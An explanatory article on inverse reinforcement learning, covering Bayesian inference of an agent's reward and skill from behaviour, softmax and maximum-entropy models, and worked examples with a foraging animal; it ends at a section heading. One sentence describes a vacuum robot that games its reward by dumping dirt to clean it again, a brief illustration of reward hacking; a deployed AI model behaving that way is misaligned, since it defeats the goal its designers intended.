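# Inferring an agent's reward and policy from its behaviour without assuming it acts optimally

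## What it means to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, a mouse or a computer program, as long as its actions affect the situations it faces next. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies a reward (a number for each thing that might happen) and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour.

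The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is recorded, and the observer is the person or program doing the inferring. Demonstrators make mistakes, so an observer who assumes they act optimally can mistake an error for a preference. For example, an observer who assumes perfect play will conclude that a chess beginner who leaves the queen undefended wanted to lose it. An observer who allows for mistakes must infer both what the demonstrator wants and how well it pursues it from the same record. Bayesian models of the problem assign joint probabilities to the two.

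### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function, written ρ, assigns a number to each state or state-action pair and represents what the agent wants. A recorded sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, or demonstration.

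A policy π is the rule by which the agent acts, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time with discounting, so the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The expected total from a state onwards is the value of that state under the policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines a policy as optimal if it attains the best possible value in every state.

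Suppose a mouse comes to a crumb worth 1. It can eat the crumb, which ends the outing, or walk two more steps without reward and then eat a piece of cheese worth 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cheese is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 when the mouse decides, so walking on is better. With γ = 0.5, the cheese is worth only 0.75, so the mouse should eat the crumb.

The figure 2.43 is the optimal Q-value of walking on: the expected discounted reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The immediate reward for walking is zero, so an action's reward and its optimal Q-value can lie far apart. An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman ties them together:

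Q\*(s, a) = ρ(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q\*(s′, a′))

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why this kind of equation can be solved. When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, which a program can find by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This takes longer when γ is close to 1. Computing optimal values or an optimal policy from a known reward in this way is called forward planning.

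An optimal agent never needs to randomise, since it can always pick an action with the highest Q-value. This makes varied behaviour hard to interpret. If a driver takes the motorway on some mornings and the back road on others, perhaps the two are equally good, or perhaps the driver sometimes chooses badly. Rawat and Rust write that economists have mostly preferred a third explanation, in which the driver chooses perfectly but knows something the observer does not, such as that morning's traffic. All three explanations can fit the same choices, but they imply different things about what the driver wants.

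### Where the problem came from

Economists were the first to study how to infer preferences from behaviour. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) traces revealed preference, the study of what purchases show about tastes, to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the shopper presumably likes the first at least as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the central result, Afriat's theorem. A finite list of prices and purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when it contains no cycle in which the shopper buys each basket when the next costs no more, and buys the last when the first is strictly cheaper. When the list meets this condition, the theorem also supplies many utility functions that fit it, because any transformation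 that preserves the ranking of baskets fits equally well.

Statisticians study a related problem called preference elicitation, which involves working out which outcomes a person prefers, and by how much, from their choices among gambles. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning is the same task in a world that changes as the agent acts. Their observer cannot choose which decisions the demonstrator faces.

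In control engineering, Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy as given and solved for the criterion it optimised in some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked for all the performance indices (measures of cost a controller might minimise) under which a given control law is optimal. For linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, Kalman found an exact test based on how the feedback loop behaves at each frequency. Some stable controllers fail this test, so they optimise no cost of that kind.

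Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, an observer must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By describing the agent as optimising a reward function, Russell's formulation kept the assumption, already made by economists and engineers, that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

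### What the answer is good for

One scientific use is to study animals, whose reward functions can't be observed directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples, citing Ng and Russell for both. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward function for each of two mice that must reach the same zone together to get a reward. In one representative pair, the leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's depended more on being close to the other mouse. The researchers had first restricted the reward functions to the two positions and the distance between them, because without prior knowledge the rewards could have depended on almost anything. This restriction influenced the result, and the trajectories alone could not have justified it.

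Economists estimate people's rewards to predict what they will do under untried conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past sales reveal little directly about how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other regimes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A description of drivers' behaviour alone would not have been enough, because that behaviour changes with the tax. The accuracy of the forecast still depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

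A program that copies its teacher's policy also copies the teacher's mistakes. If it infers the teacher's reward instead, it can plan for itself and perhaps do better. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report policies that scored higher than the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter. They add that a reward usually transfers to a new environment better than a policy does.

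Another reason to infer rewards is to give AI systems goals that people actually hold. Rewards are hard to write by hand. For example, a vacuum robot that earns a point each time it cleans up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. There is also no obvious formula for scrambling an egg well, but plenty of people can demonstrate it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

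### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

In the earlier mouse example with γ = 0.9, an observer might know that the crumb is worth 1 and see the mouse walk past it towards the cheese. Any cheese value above 1/0.81, about 1.23, would explain this, so the observation gives a lower bound on the cheese's value but no upper bound.

The problem gets worse if the observer does not know the value of the crumb. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything the mouse might do. Many rewards can therefore fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

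The same behaviour can also fit rewards that differ in more than scale. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one of them. From there, its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The demonstrator may value the state it returns to, or it may just as well value one of the other two and return because that is how to reach it.

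Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose the one under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The calculation is quick, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object that it first needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, and that in some environments no such margin exists. Revealed-preference theory keeps every utility function that fits, which better reflects the ambiguity, but the set alone doesn't distinguish natural explanations from contrived ones.

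Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and assigning a probability to each. This lets the observer use outside knowledge, combine evidence from several demonstrators, and count an odd action against a reward without ruling that reward out. They also prove that a learner uncertain about the reward gets the highest expected value by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and planning for that average.

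### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference is the standard way of getting such probabilities. The observer starts with a prior, P(ρ), which gives the probability of each reward function before any behaviour comes in. If the task looks like a search for a goal, for instance, the prior can favour rewards that are low in most states and high in a few. Next comes the likelihood, P(D | ρ), the probability that a demonstrator with reward ρ would produce the recorded behaviour D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the behaviour:

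P(ρ | D) = P(D | ρ) × P(ρ) / P(D)

Suppose two candidate rewards have prior probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the record has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the record under that reward gives 0.12 and 0.08, which sum to P(D) = 0.20. Dividing each product by P(D) gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the first reward is now more probable than the second.

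The likelihood hides the hard part. A reward function on its own does not give any action a probability; for that one needs an account of how the demonstrator turns wants into behaviour. One popular account is the softmax policy, which favours actions with higher optimal Q-values without always choosing the best. More generally, the observer can write down a policy prior, P(π | ρ), which gives the probability of each policy for a demonstrator with reward ρ. The model then has three stages: a reward drawn from P(ρ), a policy drawn from P(π | ρ), and a trajectory that the policy generates. Running Bayes' theorem backwards through them gives a posterior over reward and policy together:

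P(ρ, π | D) ∝ P(D | π) × P(π | ρ) × P(ρ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by P(D) turns the right-hand side into probabilities. Computing P(D) took one addition with two candidates, but it requires an integral over a hundred dimensions when each of a hundred states has its own unknown reward.

Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the integral. In its simplest form, a program holds one candidate reward at a time and proposes a small random change to it. It computes prior times likelihood for the new candidate and divides by the same product for the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, it moves to the new candidate. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it counts the old candidate once more. Over a long run, the share of steps spent on each candidate approaches its posterior probability. Each posterior probability is one of these products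 divided by the same P(D), so P(D) cancels in the ratio. The program usually has to compute the optimal Q-values of every new candidate, so it must repeat the forward planning at almost every step.

More data helps distinguish candidate rewards only if they predict different behaviour. If they predict the same behaviour, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of one noisy demonstrator's policy in one environment does not fully determine the reward.

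### A forager at a fork

We can do all of this by hand with a small example. A foraging animal comes to a fork in a path ten times. It goes left seven times and right three times.

The problem has one state, the fork, and two actions. Each visit ends when the forager takes what it finds, and its choice does not affect later visits. The second term of Bellman's equation is therefore zero, and the optimal Q-value of each action is its reward. One-step problems like this are called bandits, after the slot machine, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats inferring rewards from bandit choices as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. In many bandit studies the animal is still learning what reward each option gives. This forager already knows the rewards and its habits do not change, so its policy is a single number, the probability of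 going left. The ten visits are independent draws from that policy, so their order carries no information about it.

The observer considers four reward functions, written as (reward for left, reward for right).

| Reward (left, right) | What the forager wants | Optimal policy | Visits on which it chose the worse path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The left path | Always left | 3 of 10 |
| (0, 1) | The right path | Always right | 7 of 10 |
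| (0.5, 0.5) | Both paths equally, at a middling level | Any | 0 of 10 |
| (1, 1) | Both paths equally, at a high level | Any | 0 of 10 |

Under the first two rewards, some of the visits are errors, and under the last two, none are. Every visit is worth twice as much under (1, 1) as under (0.5, 0.5), but the forager's choice of path makes no difference to its reward in either case.

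## Models that assume the agent is optimal, or optimal up to noise

How much the forager's three right turns count against the reward (1, 0) depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. In the three-stage model, the policy prior, P(π | ρ), represents this assumption. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning used very narrow priors, under which the demonstrator, given a reward, follows either an optimal policy or one particular policy that departs from an optimal one by a fixed amount of noise.

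### Strict optimality

A strictly optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest optimal Q-value. If we assume the forager is strictly optimal, one right turn rules out (1, 0) and one left turn rules out (0, 1), leaving only the two rewards that make the forager indifferent. Oddly, the observer would reach the same conclusion from 999 left turns and one right turn.

Ng and Russell avoid this by starting from a policy instead of a list of visits. The observer names one action for each state, and a linear program (an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are all linear) searches for rewards that make those actions optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the test that a reward must pass. Call the demonstrated action a₁ in every state, and let P_a(i) be the list of next-state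 probabilities after action a in state i. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state i and every other action a,

(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) · (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ρ ≥ 0

The factor on the right lists the value of every state for a demonstrator who follows the policy forever. The factor on the left is how much a₁ raises or lowers the chance of reaching each state, compared with a. Their product is the demonstrated action's advantage in expected future value. Immediate rewards cancel because in this version they depend only on the state.

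An all-zero reward fits any behaviour, so the program chooses among the rewards that fit by maximising the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It also caps the size of each reward, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the gap. The behaviour doesn't support either the wide gap or the penalty, which Komanduru and Honorio describe as choices made to get a unique answer.

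Suppose the observer rounds the forager's behaviour to "always left". The reward (1, 0) has a gap of 1, the two indifferent rewards have a gap of 0, and (0, 1) fails the test, so the program picks (1, 0). This is sensible, but the observer had to discard the three right turns to get it. Rounding does not always help. For example, an animal might keep crossing between two fields when it could stay in either. Crossing from the first is optimal only if the second is worth at least as much, and crossing back is optimal only if the first is worth at least as much. So only rewards that are equal for both fields pass the test, and the penalty then pushes both to zero.

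Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to match the demonstrator's performance without necessarily recovering its reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature, and its value is the weighted sum of these totals. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, including the demonstrator's unknown ones. If the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1 and the feature expectations lie within ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε.

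Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε, and the learner can then mix the listed policies to match the demonstrator.

Abbeel and Ng point out that this need not recover the true reward. For the forager, a learner could choose a side at random once, before the first visit, and then go left every time with probability 0.7 or right every time with probability 0.3. Under each of the four candidate rewards, this learner earns the same on average as the forager. It copies whatever mistakes the forager made, and it doesn't help the observer tell which reward is the true one.

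### Softmax choice and the 2007 model

Ramachandran and Amir allowed the demonstrator to make mistakes. They assume that it is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of its separate actions. The likelihood of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value. Written as a full softmax policy, this is

π(a | s) = exp(η Q\*(s, a)) / Z(s, ρ), where Z(s, ρ) = the sum of exp(η Q\*(s, b)) over all actions b

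The normalising term Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The odds between two actions are exp(η × the difference in their Q-values), so an error is less likely the more reward it loses. Under the reward (1, 0), the forager goes left half the time if η = 0, 73% of the time if η = 1, and 99% of the time if η = 5. Doubling every reward and halving η leaves these probabilities unchanged, so fixing η sets the unit in which the observer measures reward.

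The observer also needs a reward prior P(ρ), and Ramachandran and Amir offer several. All but the last in this table treat each state's reward r as an independent draw.

| Prior | Probability density | Suits problems where |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −Rmax and Rmax | The observer knows nothing beyond a bound |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are negligible |
| Laplace | ∝ exp(−abs(r)/2σ) | Most rewards are negligible and a few are large |
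| Beta | ∝ 1/√(x(1 − x)), with x = r/Rmax | Rewards are either low or high, as in a search for a goal |
| Ising | ∝ exp(−J Σ ρ(s)ρ(s′) − H Σ ρ(s)), with the first sum over neighbouring states | Similar states have related rewards |

The Laplace prior links this model to the linear program, because its logarithm penalises absolute rewards in the same way as the program's λ term. Ramachandran and Amir state that when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, the program returns the most probable reward under their model with this prior. The Beta prior is less suited to goal-search problems than they intend, because the density they give is symmetric and makes high rewards as likely as low ones.

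The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. J sets how strongly neighbouring rewards influence each other (with the signs as printed, a negative J makes neighbours alike), and H shifts all rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir tested the prior on small adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids traps. In these games, two states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, usually have similar rewards. They recovered the rewards significantly better with the Ising prior than with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

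For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, so the policy's expected value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. A learner that plans for the mean reward therefore has the lowest expected loss in every state, where the loss is the shortfall from what it would earn if it knew the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir state this theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses of different states, but the argument only covers adding them up. A learner that cares about its worst state may do better with a policy whose losses in different states all occur under the same candidate reward, even if each loss is slightly larger on average.

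Their main experiments used random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. One type of demonstrator learned by trial and error, and the experimenters kept it from quite reaching the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over only the next k steps, with k slightly below the horizon (roughly, the number of steps before discounting makes rewards negligible). Neither was a softmax agent, so the tests departed somewhat from the model's assumptions. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than the linear program did, and its learned policies lost substantially less value.

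The second measure is fairer, because distance from the true reward penalises differences in scale that never affect behaviour, and the linear program isn't designed to recover the scale. The linear program was also the only method used for comparison, and it assumes a perfect demonstrator, whereas the demonstrators here were imperfect.

### The missing normaliser

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) write the likelihood of the whole record as exp(η × the sum of the optimal Q-values of the observed actions) divided by a constant, and then absorb that constant into the constant for the whole posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Absorbing the constant is a problem because Z(s, ρ) depends on the reward. Z is large under a reward that gives every action a high value, so leaving it out makes that reward's posterior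 probability too high.

The forager example shows how large the error is. With η = 1, the score without Z is exp(7 × reward for left + 3 × reward for right). The full likelihood is this score divided by Z¹⁰, one factor of Z for each visit. The posteriors below assume equal prior probabilities.

| Reward (left, right) | Score without Z | Posterior without Z | Likelihood with Z | Posterior with Z |
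|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | e⁷ ≈ 1,097 | 0.047 | 0.00217 | 0.521 |
| (0, 1) | e³ ≈ 20 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.010 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 0.006 | 0.00098 | 0.235 |
| (1, 1) | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 | 0.946 | 0.00098 | 0.235 |

Without Z, the observer prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0) by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1, because the three right turns add 3 to the exponent under (1, 1) and nothing under (1, 0). With Z, the observer prefers (1, 0) by about 2.2 to 1, and the two indifferent rewards score equally, as they should, since they predict the same behaviour.

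The error has the same direction in larger problems. Raising the reward of any state never lowers an optimal Q-value, so the score without Z is highest when every state has the maximum reward the prior permits. Under a uniform prior, this reward function is the most probable one whatever the demonstrator did, and it makes every action optimal.

Omitting Z does less harm if the observer only wants a policy. The posterior mean reward for the forager is (0.87, 0.36) with Z and (0.996, 0.950) without it. Both favour going left, which may partly explain why the 2007 experiments gave good results. But when Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran the 2007 method, it improved only slightly on the reward they started it from. They attribute this to its restrictive prior, and the missing Z could be another cause.

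The repair, normalising over the actions in each state, is easy, and researchers soon took it for granted. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) already described the 2007 model as normalised in this way. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis include the sum over actions in their own softmax policy. Current papers also normalise over actions. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) fits a softmax model by maximum likelihood, and begins by training a classifier to estimate the probability of each action.

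### From single actions to whole trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues addressed an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method, which gives no reason to choose among the many policies with the same feature expectations. For the forager, the single coin toss before the first visit matches seven lefts in ten, and so does a fresh toss at every visit. Among the distributions over trajectories that match, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This picks the fresh toss, because the single toss allows only two of the 1,024 possible sequences, without any evidence for ruling out the rest.

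When actions have certain outcomes, the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the features has a simple form:

P(trajectory) = exp(total reward along the trajectory) / Z(ρ)

Here Z(ρ) sums over all possible trajectories. There is no separate η, because scaling the reward has the same effect. Matching the features is equivalent to choosing the reward weights that make the observed trajectories most probable, so the model can be treated as an ordinary likelihood. For the forager, the best fit gives left a reward ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than right.

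The trajectory model differs from softmax choice when a trip has more than one decision. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over optimal Q-values gives each first turn a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the other gets 50%. The softmax probabilities can change for the return trip from B to A.

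They tested the two models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the softmax model and 72.4% for picking the fastest route. The trajectory model also gave the real routes a higher average log probability than the softmax model, −6.85 against −7.91. The gain in matched distance is small but statistically significant, and it was measured on a road map where a turn always leads where the driver expects, which is the case the trajectory model fits best.

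When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the probability of each trajectory by the probabilities of the transitions along it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how this can make the modelled agent take bad risks. In its example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route that takes two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. With no discounting, the trajectory model gives the safe route a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the successful shortcut a weight of ½ × e¹ ≈ 1.36. The failed shortcut gets ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. So the modelled agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never lands in the bad state, although half of all attempts end there. With a discount factor of 0.2, arriving sooner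 counts for more and the shortcut's share rises to 53%.

The error comes from averaging exp(reward) over outcomes, which lets one good outcome outweigh any disaster. An observer who uses this model and sees a sensible agent avoid the shortcut will underestimate how much the agent cares about the goal.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing the entropy. Causal entropy measures the spread of each action given only what has happened so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this removes a bonus the older model gives for steering towards places where the environment itself is random. The solution is a softened version of Bellman's equation:

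Q_soft(s, a) = ρ(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of V_soft(s′))

V_soft(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q_soft(s, a)) over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

The first line averages over outcomes before exponentiating, so the −100 counts in full. The second line replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation with a soft maximum, which also grows with the number of good actions available. This restores the equal shares among the three routes.

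| Model | Three equally good routes | Chance of taking the risky shortcut (no discounting) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over optimal Q-values | 50%, 25%, 25% | About 10⁻²² |
| Maximum entropy over trajectories | One third each | One third |
| Maximum causal entropy | One third each | About 10⁻²² |

The causal version is the safer default when outcomes are random, and it is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very many players. The choice between the causal version and softmax over optimal Q-values depends on the demonstrator. The causal version should better fit a driver who compares whole routes before setting off, while softmax over optimal Q-values should better fit one who decides turn by turn and expects to choose perfectly later on.

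### Errors that point the same way

The noisy models all have an advantage over strict optimality because, as Gleave and Toyer note, they treat poor actions as random mistakes. Any record of behaviour therefore has nonzero probability, and no single slip can rule out the true reward. But under a softmax policy with a positive η, a better action is always more probable than a worse one, so if a demonstrator keeps making the same mistake, the model can only explain it as something the demonstrator wants.

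Suppose the forager wants the food on the right, so its reward is (0, 1), but it misremembers which path leads there and goes left on seven of ten visits. With η = 1, the likelihood of (1, 0) is e⁴ times that of (0, 1), or about 55 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward. After 100 visits in the same proportion, the odds are e⁴⁰, more than 10¹⁷ to 1. A lower η weakens the evidence but never reverses it. The same problem arises with people who resolve every morning not to smoke but smoke every night, since an observer using this model will infer that they want to smoke.

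The experiments so far provide little evidence about this weakness. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter and learned controllers at least as good as the demonstrations, but they had made those demonstrations by adding random noise to an optimal controller. Ramachandran and Amir's short-sighted planner did err systematically, since it ignored everything beyond k steps, but k was set just below the horizon, so it ignored very little.

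## A joint prior over rewards and policies

An observer who fixes η in a softmax policy commits to one guess about the demonstrator's skill before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that η should be one of the unknowns, but they treat it as given for simplicity. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that earlier work often leaves the coefficient out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues report in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to choose it.

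Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis described a more general model in 2011, in which the observer starts with a joint prior over reward functions and policies. The observer treats the demonstrator's policy as a separate unknown and uses the observed behaviour as evidence about both the policy and the reward function.

### From the joint prior to the posterior

The model draws a reward, then a policy given that reward, then a trajectory. The joint prior is the product of the first two distributions, P(ρ, π) = P(π | ρ) × P(ρ). A fixed-η softmax model is the special case in which P(π | ρ) puts all its probability on a single policy.

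In the simplest version the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, and the demonstrator's choice depends only on its present state. The probability of a record D of T steps then alternates between factors from the environment and factors from the demonstrator:

P(D | π) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

We can collect the demonstrator's factors into one product, L(π) = π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T), and the environment's factors into another, E. The first lemma in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gives the posterior over rewards:

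P(ρ | D) = P(ρ) × ∫ L(π) P(π | ρ) dπ / (the same expression, summed or integrated over all reward functions)

E does not depend on the policy or the reward, so it factors out of the integral in the numerator and out of every term in the denominator, and cancels. Suppose a sailor steers for the harbour and a gust blows the boat onto a sandbank. The gust was equally likely whether the sailor wanted the harbour or the sandbank, so only the steering is evidence of what the sailor wanted.

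The observer still needs to know the winds, because whether a course makes sense depends on them. In the softmax case, they enter through the optimal Q-values. E cancels only if the observer knows the winds in advance. An observer who has to learn the environment from the same record would keep E, because it carries information about the environment and so, indirectly, about which actions were good.

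For each reward, the integral in the numerator averages the probability of the observed actions over every policy the demonstrator might have had, weighted by P(π | ρ). A reward therefore scores well if the policies that usually go with it would have produced the observed actions. An unusual policy that happens to fit the actions adds little to the score.

### Inferring the demonstrator's skill

To use the lemma, the observer has to choose a policy prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis keep the softmax policy and put a prior on η. A reward and a value of η fully determine the policy, so for each reward the policy prior covers a one-dimensional family of policies.

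The prior on η is a Gamma distribution, a two-parameter family over positive numbers. In the experiments both parameters are 1, which makes the density e^(−η) and the mean 1. This prior is fairly pessimistic about the demonstrator when rewards are small. If two actions differ by 1 in optimal Q-value, it gives a 63% chance that the demonstrator picks the better one less than 73% of the time, and only a 5% chance that it does so more than 95% of the time.

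We can see the effect on the forager. Take just two of its candidate rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal prior probability. The record of seven lefts and three rights has these probabilities:

Under (1, 0): e^(7η) / (1 + e^η)¹⁰

Under (0, 1): e^(3η) / (1 + e^η)¹⁰

The ratio of the two expressions is e^(4η). With η fixed at 1, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so (1, 0) has a posterior probability of 0.98. With the Gamma(1, 1) prior, the observer multiplies each expression by e^(−η) and integrates over all positive η. The results are 0.00148 and 0.00027, which gives odds of 5.5 to 1 and a posterior probability of 0.85.

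| Assumption about η | Odds for (1, 0) over (0, 1) | Posterior probability of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Fixed at 1 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Fixed at 3 | 163,000 to 1 | More than 0.9999 |
| Gamma(1, 1) prior | 5.5 to 1 | 0.85 |

The same ten visits can support almost any degree of confidence, depending on the η that the observer assumes. An observer who fixes η at 1 believes that a forager wanting the right path would take it 73% of the time, and such a forager would hardly ever go left on seven visits out of ten. An observer who doesn't know η must also consider that the forager may want the right path but choose almost at random, which would produce this record with a probability close to 1/1,024. The reward (1, 0) gives the record a probability of at most 0.0022, when η is about 0.85. That is only 2.3 times as high, so ten visits cannot rule out a nearly random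 forager that wants the right path.

The posterior also covers the forager's skill, η. The expected value of η is about 0.74 if the true reward is (1, 0) and about 0.24 if it is (0, 1). Averaged over both rewards, it is 0.66, down from a prior mean of 1. Reward and skill are dependent in the posterior, so an observer who believes that the forager wants the right path must also believe that it is bad at getting what it wants.

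Under (1, 0), the record's log-probability rises with η as long as the model predicts fewer than seven left turns in ten, and falls once it predicts more. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derive the general rule for the soft Q-values of the maximum causal entropy model. The estimate of η rises when the real demonstrator collects more of the estimated reward than the modelled one, and falls when it collects less. They use this gradient to find a single best-fitting reward and η. A Bayesian observer keeps the whole range of combinations, which matters most when the record is short.

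Fixing η at a guessed value does some harm even in simulations. Bajgar and colleagues generated demonstrators in small grid worlds with four values of η, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and fitted each with all four values. They did this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations over 30 random seeds, and measured how much probability the learner put on the best action. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less damage than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the best results came from assuming a demonstrator less rational than the real one. A low η makes each action weaker evidence, which probably keeps the learner from drawing strong conclusions from a few choices. Their method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, which the 2011 samplers could not do, but it still takes η as given, and they leave inferring it to future work.

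Treating η as unknown does not help much when the agent's mistakes all point the same way. For the forager that misremembers which path leads to its food, the odds in favour of the wrong reward after 100 visits are about 20,000 to 1 with the Gamma prior, compared with e⁴⁰ to 1 when η is fixed at 1. The Gamma prior makes the observer much less confident, but still nearly certain of the wrong reward.

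The model also gives the demonstrator a single level of skill across all states and all aspects of the task, but people may be careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single number with a list of numbers describing how much attention the demonstrator pays to each feature of the task. It fits one list to the demonstrations people give unprompted, and another to those they give after the robot has directed their attention to features they had neglected.

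A change in the scale of the rewards can offset a change in η, so when both are unknown, only the priors can separate them. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) deals with this by making each reward function sum to 1.

### Inferring the rewards the demonstrator received

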